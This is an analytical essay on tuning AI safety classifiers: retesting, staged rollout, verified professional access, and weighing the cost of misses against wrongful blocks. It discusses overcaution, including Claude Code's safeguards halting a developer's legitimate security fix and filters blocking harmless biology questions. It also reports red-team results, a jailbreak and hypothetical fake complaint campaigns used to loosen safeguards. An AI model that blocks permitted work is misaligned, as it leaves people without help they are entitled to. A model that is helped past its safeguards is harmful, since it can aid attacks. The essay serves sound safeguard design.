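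Grading introduces similar problems. To study real cybersecurity traffic, Anthropic had an AI model grade sampled sessions, and for part of that work it used a method designed to protect users' privacy. This lets a company grade many more sessions without having staff read users' conversations. But if the grader follows the same written policy as the classifier, it may repeat the classifier's mistakes. Human experts, ideally from outside the company, should check some of the grader's decisions.

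Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 itself. In a review published by MCNAIR, outside researchers encouraged Anthropic to work with third parties on new tests of chemical and biological risk and on independent risk assessments. Their advice was about dangerous abilities, not refusals, but an outside assessor would be just as useful when a company says complaints about its filter are unfounded.

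### Narrowing one rule at a time

If experts confirm that a classifier blocks most school-level questions about poisons, the company should write an exception for those questions and leave its other rules alone. Raising the threshold for all of biology would be quicker, but it would let through more requests on subjects that nobody had examined. Even if the complaints turned out to be part of a fabricated campaign, the narrow exception would have fixed a real fault without giving the organisers much else.

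The company then needs to retest harmful requests, and it should send the same ones to both versions because this makes small losses easier to detect. Suppose the old version misses 20 of 1,000 requests and the new one misses 30. If each version received a different 1,000, a gap that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. With the same 1,000, staff might find that the new version misses 12 requests the old one caught and catches only two the old one missed. A split that uneven would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

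Some of these requests should resemble the newly permitted kind, because people with bad intentions will try to make their requests fit the exception. The test also has to be hard enough that the classifier doesn't already catch everything, or staff may not notice a small loss of protection against more difficult requests. Anthropic reports, for example, that Fable 5.1's classifiers achieved the maximum score on its set of harmful cybersecurity requests.

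Outside testers can look for weaknesses that the company's staff didn't think of. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards and sent more than 6,500 requests. It didn't obtain a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, though in four sessions it produced one with help from a less capable model. Anthropic argues that the critical steps came from the weaker model in each case. These results are reassuring but limited, since determined attackers may spend much more than 74 hours.

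Once the new version passes, the company can release it in stages, starting with a random 1% of users. On the invented day, the old classifier would wrongly flag about 1,280 sessions in that group, so staff would soon see whether the new version wrongly flagged fewer. They would notice an increase in harm much more slowly. If the change let through one extra harmful request a day across all users, a 1% trial would include about one every hundred days. Releasing in stages therefore limits the damage from a mistake but can't replace the retest.

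Finally, the company should publish both error rates for each topic, measured with all its safeguards switched on. If an exact miss rate would help attackers, it could publish a range and show the precise figure to an outside auditor. Journalists could then compare the next wave of complaints with the published rates.

### Where a missed request costs most

If narrowing a rule frees *B* harmless sessions for every extra harmful one it lets through, the change does more good than harm only when one missed harmful request does less harm than *B* wrongful blocks. Suppose *B* is 3,000. For a filter on violent fiction, few people would say that letting through one unpleasant story is worse than wrongly blocking 3,000 writers. For a filter on pathogens, one missed request could contribute to many deaths, which would be worse than wrongly blocking 3,000 biologists. A 41% chance of a fault, as in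 the earlier worked example, might therefore justify loosening the fiction filter but not the pathogen filter.

Anthropic judges that the model behind Fable 5.1, like its predecessor, could meaningfully help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon, and it kept the same biological safeguards.

If anyone ran a fabricated campaign to obtain restricted help, it would probably concentrate on these safeguards. A criminal gains little from a chatbot that writes bloodier stories, but might gain a great deal from one that helps attack a hospital's computers. Companies also build the widest safety margins around the most dangerous subjects, so these filters block a lot of harmless work and attract many honest complaints, while the people at risk rarely write in to defend them. Invented complaints would be hard to tell from the honest ones.

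This is an inference from motives, since no such campaign has come to light. A rival that only wanted to embarrass a company might prefer to publicise its silliest refusals. AI companies also have strong reasons to resist pressure on their most important safeguards. In June 2026 a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, prompted US export controls, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (the same model with fewer restrictions). *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. That one weakness did Anthropic more harm than a few weeks of complaints about blocked biology questions would have done.

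A company should therefore ask for stronger evidence as the possible harm increases. For the most dangerous topics, it should use the number of complaints only to decide how soon experts investigate, and base any change to the rule on what those experts measure.

### Verified access for professionals

Many of the people these filters block are professionals with a legitimate need. A company can give them looser safeguards after checking who they are and keep the strict ones for everyone else. Suppose professionals accounted for 3,000 of the invented day's 3,840 wrongful flags on the disputed topic, and half of those professionals obtained verified access. That would remove 1,500 wrongful flags without helping an anonymous attacker. Loosening the filter for everyone might remove nearly all 3,840, but it would also help the attacker.

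For security work, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels of access:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Permitted work** | Analysing malware, confirming weaknesses, responding to attacks | Authorised test attacks on computer systems | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| **Who can apply** | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
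| **Maximum number of users** | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| **Target for a decision** | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None, and the US government takes part in the review |

Individuals must provide government identification and may have to take a selfie. For Red Team Access, companies also need evidence of their work, such as professional certifications or a test report. Anthropic prefers documents it can check with an independent source and says a screenshot usually isn't enough. It can withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

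Anthropic's arrangements for biologists are newer. In August 2026 Anthropic said that researchers in biology and chemistry were still limited to its less capable Opus models, and that it had just enrolled the first participants in a programme it was developing with the US government. Vetted life scientists can now apply to use Mythos 5.2. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers", and offers less restricted models to selected life-science institutions that have service agreements with it. An independent researcher outside those institutions would not be eligible.

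Verifying users also makes their complaints easier to judge, because the company knows who they are and what work it has approved for them, and it usually has a record of the session. But it shouldn't treat verified users as typical, because the group excludes people who can't or won't prove their identity.

Some people object to the checks themselves. In April 2026, TechRadar reported that users were worried about what might happen to their identity documents. Anthropic says that an outside company, Persona, holds the documents and selfies, and that Anthropic staff can view them when necessary but don't copy them. This reduces the number of copies that someone could steal, but users have to trust two companies instead of one.

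*Fuck your AI safeguards* (./techtipsy, 2026) makes a fuller case against verification. The software developer who wrote it had asked Claude Code to look for security weaknesses in a product he was working on. Claude Code found one that took a single line to fix before the safeguards stopped the work. He objected to handing over a passport or identity card, losing any exemption from data storage, and waiting days for permission to protect his own service.

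He was only partly right about data storage, because customers who already have an exemption for Anthropic's most advanced models can keep it for work on their own systems. His main complaint may have been justified even under Anthropic's rules, which say that people don't need verification to fix known problems in their code. Staff could check this by finding and replaying the session. The two-day target is too slow for someone who has just found a security hole in a live service, though it is reasonable for someone planning next month's work.

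The developer also argued that criminals don't apply for approval, because they can use models without safeguards. That is a good argument against blocking tasks that freely available models already do well. It is weaker when the restricted model is much more capable, because an attacker who has to switch then gets less capable help. For this job, the freely available model he switched to, GLM 5.3, was good enough to confirm the weakness and help him fix it.
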